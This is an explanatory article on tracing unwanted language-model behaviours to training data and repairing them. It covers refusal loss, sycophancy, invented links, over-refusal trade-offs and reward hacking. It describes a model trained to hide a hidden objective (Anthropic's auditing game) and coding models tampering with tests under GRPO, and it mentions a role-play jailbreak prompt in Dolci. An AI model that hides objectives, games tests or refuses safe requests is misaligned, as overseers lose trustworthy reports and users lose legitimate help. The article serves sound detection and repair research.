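Ranking the full dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge. These figures exclude the cost of finding the 150 prompts used by the probe and the gradient method, which the judge didn't need. To find them, the researchers generated 100 answers to each of 8,000 requests, with and without the formatting instruction, from both versions of the model, then graded all 3.2 million answers with GPT-5-mini. The probe's price advantage over the judge is therefore clearest when a developer already has examples of the fault or wants to rank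 several datasets.

### What label swapping says about the data

Goodfire infers from the success of label swapping that many of the highest-ranked pairs were mislabelled. Ai2's method of building the dataset makes this plausible. GPT-4o graded several responses to each prompt, and Ai2 used the highest-scoring one as the chosen response and a random one of the others as the rejected response. If GPT-4o gave credit for following instructions, a response that met a word limit could score higher than a refusal even when refusing was right.

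The 78% fall is by itself weak evidence that the original labels were wrong. If a pair pushes the model towards compliance by one unit, removing it takes that unit away, but swapping its labels also adds a unit in the other direction. Swapping should therefore reduce compliance more than removal, even if the original labels were right. The content of the pairs is better evidence, because people can read them and judge which response should have won.

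Some of those judgements are difficult because several of the top pairs contained requests for crude comedy or mockery, and people may disagree about when a model should refuse. The dataset also had doubtful labels that favoured refusal. In one of the five lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen response refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. Swapping labels by rank alone corrects only the errors that favour compliance, so it would be safer for a developer to read a sample of the pairs first and decide on a refusal policy.

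If the labels were wrong, the developer would also have to correct the grading before collecting more pairs, as with a reward model that scores long responses too highly.

### Other formatting instructions

A repair that worked only for word limits would leave most of the fault in place, so Goodfire also tested the repaired models on requests with two instructions added from a more varied pool. The models again gave fewer harmful answers, and the ranking methods differed from one another in much the same way as before. This test used only 10 requests, so it is evidence that some of the improvement carried over but can't show how much. The fault also appeared with more naturally worded prompts.

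Goodfire also tried to find faults without knowing what to look for. The researchers took ordinary prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, computed the change in the model's answer to each, and compared it by cosine similarity with a random sample of preference pairs. They grouped prompts and pairs with similar patterns of similarity. Some groups reflected longer greetings or changes in formatting, and two contained harmful requests that the model had begun to answer. The researchers don't claim that this method would have revealed the role of formatting instructions, because the groups also included harmful requests without such instructions.

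### Concept Influence

Goodfire's ranking compares activations and never calculates what training on a pair would do to the model. Influence functions estimate this directly. For a training example z and some measured quantity φ, the influence is

I(z, φ) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the example, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. ∇φ measures how φ changes with the parameters, and H describes how the loss curves around the trained model. A positive influence means that giving the example more weight in training would raise φ.

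Usually φ is the loss on one test response, so an example can score highly because it shares words or topics with that response, even if it doesn't teach the behaviour. *Concept Influence* replaces φ with the activation along a concept vector, v · a(x). The score then estimates how much an example strengthens a concept such as "evil", rather than how much it helps the model produce one particular evil answer.

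In one test, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending violence, and also mentioned identity checks and free speech. The researchers grouped the training examples by the SAE features active in them. Standard influence functions gave the highest scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence gave the highest scores to groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, which are more closely related to the trait.

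The researchers then tested whether better rankings led to better repairs. They used four datasets in which half the examples were sound and half contained insecure code, bad medical advice, extreme opinions or mathematical errors. They removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the examples ranked highest by Concept Influence reduced the unwanted traits more reliably than removing those ranked highest by standard influence functions. Training on only the most influential examples in the insecure-code dataset gave an evil score about ten times as high as training on the whole dataset, which gave a score near 1 out of 100.

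Concept Influence is slow, but simplifying its formula gives two faster methods. The first omits the curvature and the terms that link one input to another, and is roughly the projection difference used with persona vectors. The second, called a "vector filter", also omits the model's own response and measures how strongly an example activates the vector. The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 examples, excluding the time spent preparing H.

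| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

The faster methods worked well when the bad examples resembled the behaviour under test, as extreme opinions resemble evil answers. They were less reliable for mathematical errors, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. Training on arithmetic mistakes can make a model more evil, even though the mistakes themselves don't look evil. The slower method is therefore most useful for examples that a human reader would also miss. For sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B, however, the projection difference did better than the slower method on the opinion and medical datasets.

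Half of the examples in these datasets were bad, far more than a developer would expect in real data. The researchers also used OASST1, a public collection of conversations written by people, of which about 2–3% are toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on a conversation test from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter gave the best result. Training on the 5% of conversations it ranked safest gave the same conversation score of 67 with an evil score of 0.8, though this reduction in evil is small on a 100-point scale.

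### When removing the examples has no effect

These repairs assume that a limited set of examples causes the behaviour. Rosser and Lee (2026) found that this is often false. They fine-tuned a partly trained version of OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours that became more common, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with a probe, a language-model judge, a gradient method and a method based on Goodfire's. Then they removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model.

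For most behaviours, removing the training examples traced to the behaviour worked no better than removing the same number at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top-ranked 10% did not make the model say it less. Deleting every bold marker from the training text did not reduce the share of answers with bold text either. Most of the behaviours also appeared when the researchers trained the model only on coding problems.

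Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned these habits as part of a general assistant character, and that almost any assistant-style training brings them out. Refusal was the main exception. It did not increase after training on coding problems alone. Removing the top-ranked examples reduced it, and adding such examples to the coding data brought it back.

This makes the OLMo 2 case favourable, because the fault was a change in refusals. Similar methods may do much worse on a habit such as flattery, which could be spread over the whole dataset or come from an earlier stage of training. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Rosser and Lee used supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO and trained on only a small part of the usual dataset. A developer should still always compare a targeted removal with a random one of the same size.

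The same ranking methods did work when the researchers added a clear cause to the training data. They trained the model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations, which made it give misaligned answers on other topics. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

| Ranking method | Share of removed examples that were risky advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
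|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Gradient method | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The judge easily outperformed the other methods here, whereas Goodfire's probe outperformed its judge on OLMo 2. Risky financial advice is easy to recognise by reading. In OLMo 2, the judge rated only toxicity, and prompting it to consider formatting instructions as well did not help. The gradient method removed slightly more of the bad examples than the method based on activation differences but left twice as much misalignment, so some bad examples must have mattered more than others. Evaluating a method therefore requires retraining the model, not just counting the bad examples the method finds.

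### SAE latent attribution

Before searching the data, a developer may want to know which internal feature produces the fault. OpenAI researchers previously looked for such features by comparing a model before and after a harmful fine-tuning run. They selected the SAE features whose activation had changed most, then steered the model with each one to see whether it affected the behaviour. This method requires two closely related models, and the features that change most may not cause the fault. For example, fine-tuning on medical text will also change the activation of features for medical vocabulary.

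Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a method that needs only the faulty model. They collect prompts to which the model sometimes responds badly and sometimes well. For each feature, they estimate how much less likely a response would become if the feature returned to its average level:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

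Here d is the feature's direction, a is its activation on the prompt, ā is its average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on the response. Suppose the feature is 2 units above its average and each extra unit lowers the loss on the bad response by 0.5. Then δ is 1.0 for the bad response. If δ is 0.2 for the good response, the difference of 0.8 suggests that the feature raises the likelihood of the bad response more than that of the good one. A feature that is inactive on the prompt scores close to zero, even if increasing its activation could produce the fault.

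The formula is an approximation that assumes the gradient stays roughly constant between the two activation levels. It is fast, which matters because the researchers typically use an SAE with 2 million features, too many to remove one at a time. They steered with the 100 highest-scoring features to check the result.

The researchers tested this on two models. One had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and the other validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. They used 35 pairs of responses for the first model and 148 for the second. In both cases, more of the top 100 features changed the behaviour, and the average effect was larger, than when the researchers chose features by comparing two models. The same feature, which responded to outraged political writing, ranked first in both cases. Strengthening it in models without these problems increased misalignment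 by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing diagnosed the problem but did not trace the feature to particular fine-tuning examples, change the data or retrain. A developer could next rank training examples by how strongly they activate the feature, much as the vector filter does. But a feature this general would probably also flag legitimate political argument, so the developer would need to test the effect of removing the flagged examples.

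### Anthropic's auditing game

The developer of a real model may not know which behaviours share a cause. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested whether investigators could find a common cause planted in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide this. The model also exploited the other five, as well as new ones it read about in a prompt. It had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models favour.

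Four teams investigated the model without knowing about this training. The table shows how long each took to discover that the model had learned about reward-model errors.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model, training data, SAEs | Odd behaviours, then an SAE feature | 11 | 31 |
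| 3 | Model, training data, no SAEs | Hints from the model, then a keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Not found | 14+ | 70+ |

The invented documents made up only 0.01% of the 4.5 million pretraining sequences that the first three teams received. Team 1's researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which features became active. One feature was most active on the invented documents, so the researcher found the cause directly. Team 3 wrote the beginning of the model's answers as if the model were revealing private notes, then let it continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models, which gave the team words to search for.

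Researchers interpret an SAE feature by reading the training text that activates it, so the SAE acted partly as a search index. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary text search with Team 1's sentence as the query ranked one of the invented documents 20th, close enough to the top for a person to find it. The fast result therefore does not prove that the SAE was necessary.

SAE features worked better than text search when the investigator started from an example of the behaviour. Given a conversation where the model put chocolate in a recipe, a text search usually failed because the invented documents don't resemble recipes, but the features active in the conversation could still lead to the documents. Starting from an example is also more realistic, because developers usually notice odd behaviour before they have a theory about it.

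The game was easier than most real cases in one respect: its training data explicitly described the cause of the behaviour, whereas the OLMo 2 dataset contains no document stating that a word limit makes a harmful request acceptable. The teams' times are also weak evidence of which method is fastest, because there were only four teams and they differed in size. The study ended once the teams had explained the behaviour, and nobody removed the documents and retrained the model to test whether the objective disappeared.

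### Tracing faults in deployed models

Developers can also search training data using descriptions in ordinary language. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied faults such as Claude Haiku 4.5 answering "Is 5+8=13?" by saying this is incorrect, then giving 13 as the correct answer. They suggest that models learn such responses from accidental patterns in separate blocks of training data. For instance, if the prompts in a coding dataset are unusually formal, a model may learn to answer formal questions with code. Their tool, TURF, describes a prompt's features in words and looks for training examples that combine those features with the unwanted response. They applied it to Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, and removed data to test whether the patterns it found caused the behaviour.

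*Natural language autoencoders* turn activations into descriptions of this kind. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Automated investigators using this tool could find the hidden objective in the auditing-game model without seeing its training data. The descriptions sometimes contain false details, so the researchers look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and check those themes by other means.

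Researchers used the tool on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had detected weak cues that the user was not a native English speaker, well before it switched languages. This led the researchers to malformed training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. An English prompt with a hint of Russian therefore predicted a Russian answer in training. Translating the responses or deleting the pairs would remove that correlation.

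## Auditing a preference dataset before training on it

A developer can trace a fault to its training examples only after training the model and noticing the fault. They could find the problem sooner by auditing the preference data for differences between chosen and rejected responses that nobody meant to reward.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to audit Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 built for its OLMo 3 models. The researchers work at Goodfire, the company that traced the fault in OLMo 2. They predicted how DPO on Dolci would change a model, trained the model to check, and then tried to prevent the unwanted changes.

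### Finding what the labels favour

The audit uses a model that has learned from example conversations but not yet from preferences, in this case a version of Llama-3.1-8B. It works as follows:

1. Run both responses in each pair through the model and record which SAE features are active in each one. The SAE has about 65,000 features.
2. Group features that tend to be active in the same texts. A single feature can be too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the researchers worked with 814 groups.
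3. Sort the pairs into 512 topics, using the features that are active in either response.
4. For each pair and each feature group, count the features active only in the chosen response, subtract those active only in the rejected one, and divide by the size of the group. This gives a score u between −1 and 1.
5. Compare the average score within a topic to the average over all other pairs: Δ = mean u inside the topic − mean u outside it.

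Suppose a group contains ten features related to refusing. In one pair, six of them are active only in the rejected response and one is active only in the chosen response, so u = (1 − 6)/10 = −0.5. If the average u is −0.4 for pairs about illegal drugs and −0.1 for other pairs, the difference Δ is −0.3. Refusing is therefore more strongly associated with rejection on this topic than on others.

The third step does not use information about which response won. Sorting the pairs by the difference between chosen and rejected responses would have made the later test for such differences circular. The last step's comparison with other topics corrects for general patterns. For example, if chosen responses are usually longer, almost every feature will be active in them more often. The correction also hides any preference that is equally strong on every topic, so a developer should also look at the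 averages for the whole dataset.

With more than 400,000 combinations of topic and feature group, some large differences will arise by chance. The researchers therefore calculated Δ separately on two halves of the data and kept a combination only if both values had the same sign. A meaningless difference would pass that check about half the time. The researchers also ranked the remaining combinations by the smaller of the two values, which gives better protection. Goodfire has published a viewer for Dolci that shows whether each combination passed the sign check.

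### Preferences that depend on the prompt

A preference can be right for some prompts and wrong for others. If chosen responses refuse more often when users ask how to build weapons, the labels probably match what the developer wants. If they also refuse more often when users ask for harmless advice, the model may learn to refuse too much.

The first version of the audit scans the whole dataset for places where the labels favour a given kind of response. The researchers also built a second version that can find patterns confined to certain prompts, such as physics questions. It groups the features that are active in prompts, picks the prompts in which a group is most active, and tests whether the chosen and rejected responses to those prompts differ in an unusual way.

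### How well the audit predicted training

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci with DPO. They sampled the model's answers to Dolci prompts before and after training and measured how much each feature group had changed. For the first version of the audit, R² was 0.9, meaning the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes. For the prompt-specific version, it was 0.58. The lower figure is not surprising, because many prompt groups each made up only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs.

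These are strong results for a method that needs no trial training run, but the conditions were favourable. The prompts came from the training dataset, and the study used SAE features both to make the predictions and to measure the outcomes. The figures therefore don't show how well the audit predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. The study also didn't compare the audit with a simpler method, such as having a language model read a sample of pairs and guess what training would change. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's announcement of the work, argues that a language model would have to guess what the trained model will learn, whereas the SAE measures it. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

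Comparing chosen and rejected responses also leaves out what the model would have written itself. Suppose the chosen response to a dangerous request gives a vague answer and the rejected one gives full instructions. The chosen response is more cautious than the rejected one, but a model that would have refused outright could still become less cautious by imitating it. The projection difference used with persona vectors avoids this problem by comparing the data with the model's own answers.

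### What the audit found in Dolci

The first version of the audit found many pairs in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request and the rejected response refused. Goodfire describes one prompt that is set in a fictional world without ethics, where the model must play a rogue AI and find someone who sells a certain substance. The chosen response complied. Standard safety tests confirmed that the model refused fewer harmful requests after DPO.

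The prompt-specific version found four narrower problems:

- **Praise for physics questions.** Chosen responses to confused questions about quantum mechanics opened by telling users how deep their thinking was. After DPO, the model praised even nonsensical physics questions. Its scores on general tests of sycophancy hardly changed, so those tests would have missed the problem.
- **Invented links.** When users asked for resources on sensitive subjects such as discrimination, chosen responses often included web links. After DPO, the model produced many more links, and almost all of them were invented.
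- **Knowledge of benchmarks.** Some prompts asked which dataset would suit a research idea. The chosen responses described the right dataset at length, while the rejected ones gave only its name. After DPO, the model was better at recognising well-known test datasets, which makes its scores on them harder to trust.
- **Odd fan fiction.** In one group of prompts, users asked for stories in which characters bathe in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. The chosen responses wrote the story and the rejected ones declined.

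An audit can find problems that nobody would think to test for, such as the fan fiction. The invented links most closely fit the definition of a shortcut. A link is a sign of a well-sourced answer if it leads to a real page, but the model learned to produce links with no real pages behind them.

### A simpler audit of seven datasets

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) had already used SAEs to describe preference data, with a method that doesn't need access to the model being trained. They used a general-purpose text model to turn each response into a vector, then subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. They trained a small SAE on these differences, with 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. A language model described each feature after reading five pairs in which that feature was strong, and the researchers discarded descriptions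 that did not match the feature on other pairs.

To find out which features the labels favour, they fitted

P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where z is the strength of the feature, ℓ is the difference in length between the responses, and σ converts the total to a probability. Without the length term, any feature common in long answers could seem popular.

The preferences in the seven datasets often conflicted. In LMArena, where members of the public vote between chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points. Reddit users preferred informal language, while annotators for the PRISM dataset preferred a neutral and formal tone. Many developers mix such datasets and may be training their models on contradictory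 signals.

The features captured much of the information in the labels, predicting the preferred response with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data and 0.5 for guessing. One dataset included annotators' written reasons, which the method did not use. At least one of the four active features matched the stated reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random.

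Movva and colleagues point out that a feature can predict the annotators' choices without causing them. For example, annotators may prefer answers with headings because those answers are more thorough. A model can learn to add the headings anyway, so the audit is useful even when it can't identify the annotators' reasons.

This method uses only 32 features for a whole dataset, so it suits broad preferences and would probably miss a habit found in 0.1% of the pairs. It also analyses only the responses, since adding the prompt did not improve its predictions. That is reasonable for formatting or refusals in general, but a developer looking for something like the physics praise needs to know which prompts trigger it.

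### Explaining away a concept

Once an audit has found an unwanted preference, the developer has to keep the model from learning it while preserving what else the labels teach. Bhalla and colleagues start from a standard result about training with a reward r and a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The best possible model under these conditions is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

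Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives response y to prompt x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward.

The reward combines many qualities, such as accuracy, tone and formatting. If a detector gives each response a score s for an unwanted concept, the developer can subtract it:

r′ = r − λs

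where λ sets the size of the correction. The researchers call this "explaining away" the concept, because s accounts for part of the reward and the model no longer has to learn that part.

Suppose the original model is equally likely to write an answer with or without bold text, and β is 1. If the bold version has a reward of 3 and the plain version 2, training makes the bold version e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the plain one. Let s be 1 for the bold version and 0 for the plain one, and subtract λs from each reward. With λ = 1, both rewards are 2 and the versions stay equally likely. With λ = 2, the plain version becomes 2.7 times as likely as the bold one, so the correction has introduced a bias against bold text.

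Changing the reward directly in this way is called reward shaping. For DPO, the researchers put the score into the loss:

L = −log σ(βΔ_θ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻))

Δ_θ measures how far training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and s⁺ and s⁻ are the concept scores of the two responses. At the start of training Δ_θ is zero, and without the correction every pair pushes the model with a strength of 0.5. A correction of 3 lowers the strength to about 0.05, because the concept already explains why the chosen response won. A correction of −3 raises it to about 0.95, so a pair with that correction counts about 20 times as much as a pair with a correction of 3.

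Bhalla and colleagues show that several other repairs follow the same principle. Filtering removes the pairs, or the individual words, in which the concept explains the preference. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting make the concept more likely during training without relying on weight changes, so the weights don't have to change as much.

The argument depends on the concepts being independent. If the detector for bold text also responds to clear organisation, subtracting its score will also make the model's answers less organised.

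### A test with planted traits

The researchers first tried the repairs on traits they had planted in the data, including excessive cheerfulness, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. They planted the traits by rewriting about 5% of the example conversations and replacing 5% of the preference pairs. The model trained on the goblin data mentioned goblins in about half of its answers. Reward shaping, steering and inoculation prompting substantially reduced most of the traits. Except on the goblin trait, filtering individual words worked less well, because a trait like overconfidence is spread over a whole answer.

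Goodfire's announcement says that the audit also found the goblins in the data. The paper describes only the repair, for which the researchers already knew what to look for and built a concept vector from separate examples of the trait. The planted traits are therefore good evidence that the repairs work, but not that the audit can find an unknown problem.

### Formatting and its side effects

DPO on Dolci made the model use more bold text, emoji, horizontal rules, tables and em dashes. The researchers tried to suppress one of these at a time and counted all five in the model's answers. A computer can count them exactly, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

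Reward shaping and word-level filtering worked best, and often returned formatting to about its pre-DPO level with little loss of accuracy on reasoning tests. Results varied considerably with the kind of detector. Rosser and Lee deleted bold markers from supervised fine-tuning data without success. A behavior learned from a direct contrast between two responses may be easier to remove than one learned from supervised fine-tuning.

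Most methods also reduced styles that the researchers had not targeted. For example, a probe for bold text responded to formatting in general, even though its training data included examples of another style to discourage this. A developer who wants plainer answers overall may welcome the extra reductions, but one who wants to remove emoji and keep tables would not.

SAE features had smaller off-target effects but reduced the targeted style less. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that both results occur because an SAE tends to split a broad concept into narrow ones. For example, it may have one feature for bold text in ordinary documents and another for bold text in mathematical typesetting. Their experiments used a single feature for each style, which would have missed the other variants. Combining all the features for a style might reduce it more, but could also bring back some of the off-target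 effects.

### Refusing harmful requests

To repair the loss of refusals, the researchers used a simple concept vector instead of SAE features. They computed it from harmful and harmless prompts and scored each response by how strongly it activated the vector. They then either removed the 5% of pairs that most favoured complying over refusing, or used reward shaping to increase the reward for refusing.

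The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer, averaged over several tests, and the share of safe requests that the model answered. The largest model was trained on the Tülu 3 preference data, and the other three on Dolci.

| Model | Measure | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | DPO with filtering | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful answers | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
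| | Safe requests answered | 88.8% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 84.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Harmful answers | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| | Safe requests answered | 89.6% | 98.0% | 93.2% | 80.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Harmful answers | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| | Safe requests answered | 90.0% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 96.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B | Harmful answers | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| | Safe requests answered | 88.4% | 97.6% | 94.0% | 85.6% |

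Reward shaping produced the fewest harmful answers on all four models, and accuracy on reasoning tests stayed within about 1 percentage point of ordinary DPO. The harmful requests came from public safety tests outside the training data, so this result is the study's best evidence that a repair can generalise.

In Bhalla and colleagues' results, reward shaping left three of the four models answering fewer safe requests than before DPO. That doesn't fit well with their description of it as the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering prevented fewer harmful answers but kept more of the improvement on safe requests. On OLMo 3 7B, filtering reduced harmful answers by 7.4 points and answers to safe requests by 4.8, while reward shaping reduced them by 11.8 and 17.6.

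For the two smaller models, the researchers tried several settings and reported the best, so a developer should expect somewhat worse results. For the two larger models, they used a single setting for each of these two methods. Filtering reduced those models' harmful answers to about 5%, and they still answered at least 94% of safe requests. A developer who wants to undo the damage from DPO could start with filtering, and turn to reward shaping if the model needs to be stricter than it was before. A smaller λ might give a better balance than the settings in the table.

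Steering was harder to get right. On the 70B model, steering while the model learned from the chosen responses lowered harmful answers only from 19.7% to 17.9%. On some models, this also made the refusal vector less effective, possibly because the model had learned to counteract it. Steering on the rejected responses, so that the vector accounted for a refusal being rejected, lowered harmful answers to 8.8%. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and the researchers dropped it from these experiments.

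Movva and colleagues repaired a similar fault by using their anti-refusal feature to find harmful examples in the LMArena data and relabelling them. This raised the safety score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 37% without lowering overall performance. The benchmark measures how a model ranks answers, so the result doesn't show how a chatbot trained on the relabelled data would behave. Preferences against refusing appear in LMArena, Dolci and the OLMo 2 data that Goodfire repaired, so developers should probably check for them in any new preference dataset.

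### Four narrow behaviours

The repairs worked much less well on the problems that depended on the prompt. The researchers tested each problem with 100 prompts. The table shows the best result from the repairs they tried on Llama-3.1-8B, and how much of the increase caused by DPO that repair undid.

| Behaviour | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Best repair | Increase undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 23% | 12% |
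| Fan-fiction score | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | 7% |
| Number of invented links | 37 | 412 | 354 | 15% |
| Praise for physics questions | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | 44% |

A language model scored the fan fiction and praise, with higher scores meaning more of the unwanted behaviour. Only the fall in invented links was statistically reliable. The repair for physics praise undid a larger share of the increase, and a test with more prompts might show that this effect was real. Some repairs increased the behaviour they were meant to reduce. For example, after the whole group of benchmark prompts was removed, the model named benchmarks 28% of the time, slightly more than with no repair.

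The fan fiction persisted after the researchers removed every prompt containing the relevant words. They found a much larger group of such stories in the example conversations that OLMo models are trained on before DPO. They suggest that the model had already learned to write these stories, and that other preference pairs, perhaps ones favouring fiction in general, strengthened the tendency. They did not test this by removing the stories from the earlier data and retraining. If they are right, a developer who audits only the preference data can find a problem that changing that data won't fix.

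The physics praise is hard to correct for a different reason. Dolci contained few clear examples of sycophancy apart from the physics prompts, and the model was already quite sycophantic before DPO. Stronger reward shaping brought general sycophancy back to roughly its pre-DPO level but no lower, and very strong shaping reduced accuracy. When the responses in a pair hardly differ in sycophancy, correcting for it has little effect on what the model learns.

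A lack of examples is a weaker explanation for the invented links. The researchers removed 9,732 pairs whose chosen responses contained links, or 3.75% of the dataset, but the model still produced almost ten times as many invented links as before DPO. It may have learned a broader preference for detailed, authoritative-looking answers, of which links are one part. Filtering out pairs that contain web addresses can't remove such a preference.

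Entangled concepts may limit all of these repairs. Praising a physics question involves a subject, a tone and a judgement about whether the question makes sense. A developer wants to change only how the model responds to bad questions, while keeping it polite and willing to agree with good ones. A single "sycophancy" score can't separate these behaviors. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that future methods should represent how concepts relate, for instance by treating tables and bold text as parts of a broader style.

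### Strengthening a trait in part of the data

Reward shaping can also strengthen a trait a developer wants. Bhalla and colleagues made a model more playful by applying a correction to every pair in Dolci. Stronger corrections made the answers more playful but lowered average accuracy on reasoning tests, by 0.3 points at the weakest setting and 10.7 at the strongest, where the model could solve almost no logic puzzles.

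They then made the model's creative writing more poetic by applying the correction to about 6,400 pairs, 2.4% of the dataset, in which the chosen response was a story, poem or similar work. The model's Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, rose by 40 points on a creative-writing test. Average accuracy stayed within 1 point of ordinary DPO at every setting, and answers to other prompts barely changed.

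Restricting a correction to the relevant pairs therefore seems a good way to limit off-target effects, but the evidence is incomplete because the two experiments used different traits and the second corrected far fewer pairs. The researchers see the success as a sign that reward shaping works when the data represent a behaviour clearly, and that the narrow repairs failed because their data did not. But the invented links appeared in a larger share of the dataset than the creative writing did, so the number of examples can't be the whole explanation. Adding a tone that the model can already produce may be easier than removing a habit that several parts of the data support.

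### Commercial interests and independent checks

Goodfire is building these methods into Silico, a platform it offers to companies that train models, so it has a commercial interest in the results. It does acknowledge in its announcement that the repairs only partly fixed the invented links and the physics praise. The company plans to try rewriting the examples that cause these problems, which could replace an invented link with a real source instead of removing the pair.

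Ai2 published its own account of the study in September 2026, confirming that Goodfire's researchers could change one part of the OLMo training process and compare the result with Ai2's official models. Ai2 does not report repeating the experiments, and it has a reason to publicise the findings, since they show the value of the open data and models it releases. The earlier work on OLMo 2 supports the finding about refusals, but it also came from Goodfire.

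Movva and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley and Meta, provide independent evidence for the narrower claim that SAE features can reveal preferences in a dataset that its makers would not want a model to learn. They did not test whether their descriptions predict how a model's behaviour changes after training.

Other researchers can repeat the Dolci study because the dataset and the OLMo models are public. They would first have to settle which layer and training data to use for the SAE, because Bhalla and colleagues' paper gives different ones in its main text and appendix. A useful replication would test the predictions on prompts from outside Dolci and compare them with predictions from a language model given the same pairs.

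## Finding and repairing the causes of reward hacking

DPO trains a model on a fixed set of preference pairs, so a developer can audit every example before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, and these change as it learns, so it can find shortcuts that nobody put in the data.

### Why training by reward finds loopholes

For each prompt x, reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward

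J = Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y)

where the sum runs over all possible responses, π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y, and r is the reward for that response. The model can't try every response, so it learns from the ones it happens to write. A common algorithm called GRPO has the model write a group of responses to each prompt. It then makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

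Suppose a coding model writes 16 programs for a hard problem. Fifteen fail the tests but earn a reward of 0.5 each because they compile. One tampers with the tests and earns 3.5. The average is about 0.69, so the tampering program is 2.8 points above average and each of the others is 0.2 below. Training makes tampering more likely, so the next batch contains more of it, and the behavior can spread quickly.

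Even a rare hack can start this process. A run with 256 responses at each of 400 steps produces 102,400 in total, so a hack that appears once in a thousand responses would come up about 100 times even if training never made it more common.

A rebalanced dataset stays fixed, but a model trained by reward keeps producing new responses after a repair. If the developer closes one loophole, training may reinforce another, much as removing one shortcut can leave a classifier more vulnerable to a second.

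A developer can repair the reward model that scores the responses or the environment, meaning the tasks, tools and rules under which the model being trained earns reward. A developer can also add a penalty to the training signal whenever a detector finds a hack.

### A reward model with readable parts

An ordinary reward model produces a single score, which doesn't show what earned it. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model whose score is a sum over SAE features:

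r(x, y) = Σ wᵢzᵢ

Here zᵢ is the activity of feature i at the end of the response, and wᵢ is a weight learned from preference pairs. The researchers trained the SAE on activations from the middle of a Llama-3 model, discarded the later layers and applied the weights directly to the SAE features. The largest version has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response, so a person can list every feature that contributed to a score.

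GPT-4o labelled the features from passages that activated them. One feature for harmful or illegal advice had a negative weight, as a developer would hope. Another, labelled "ethical considerations", had a positive weight, but one of its three published examples is a stock closing line that invites further questions. A language model trained on this reward might learn to add the line to every answer. Developers should read the examples as well as the labels.

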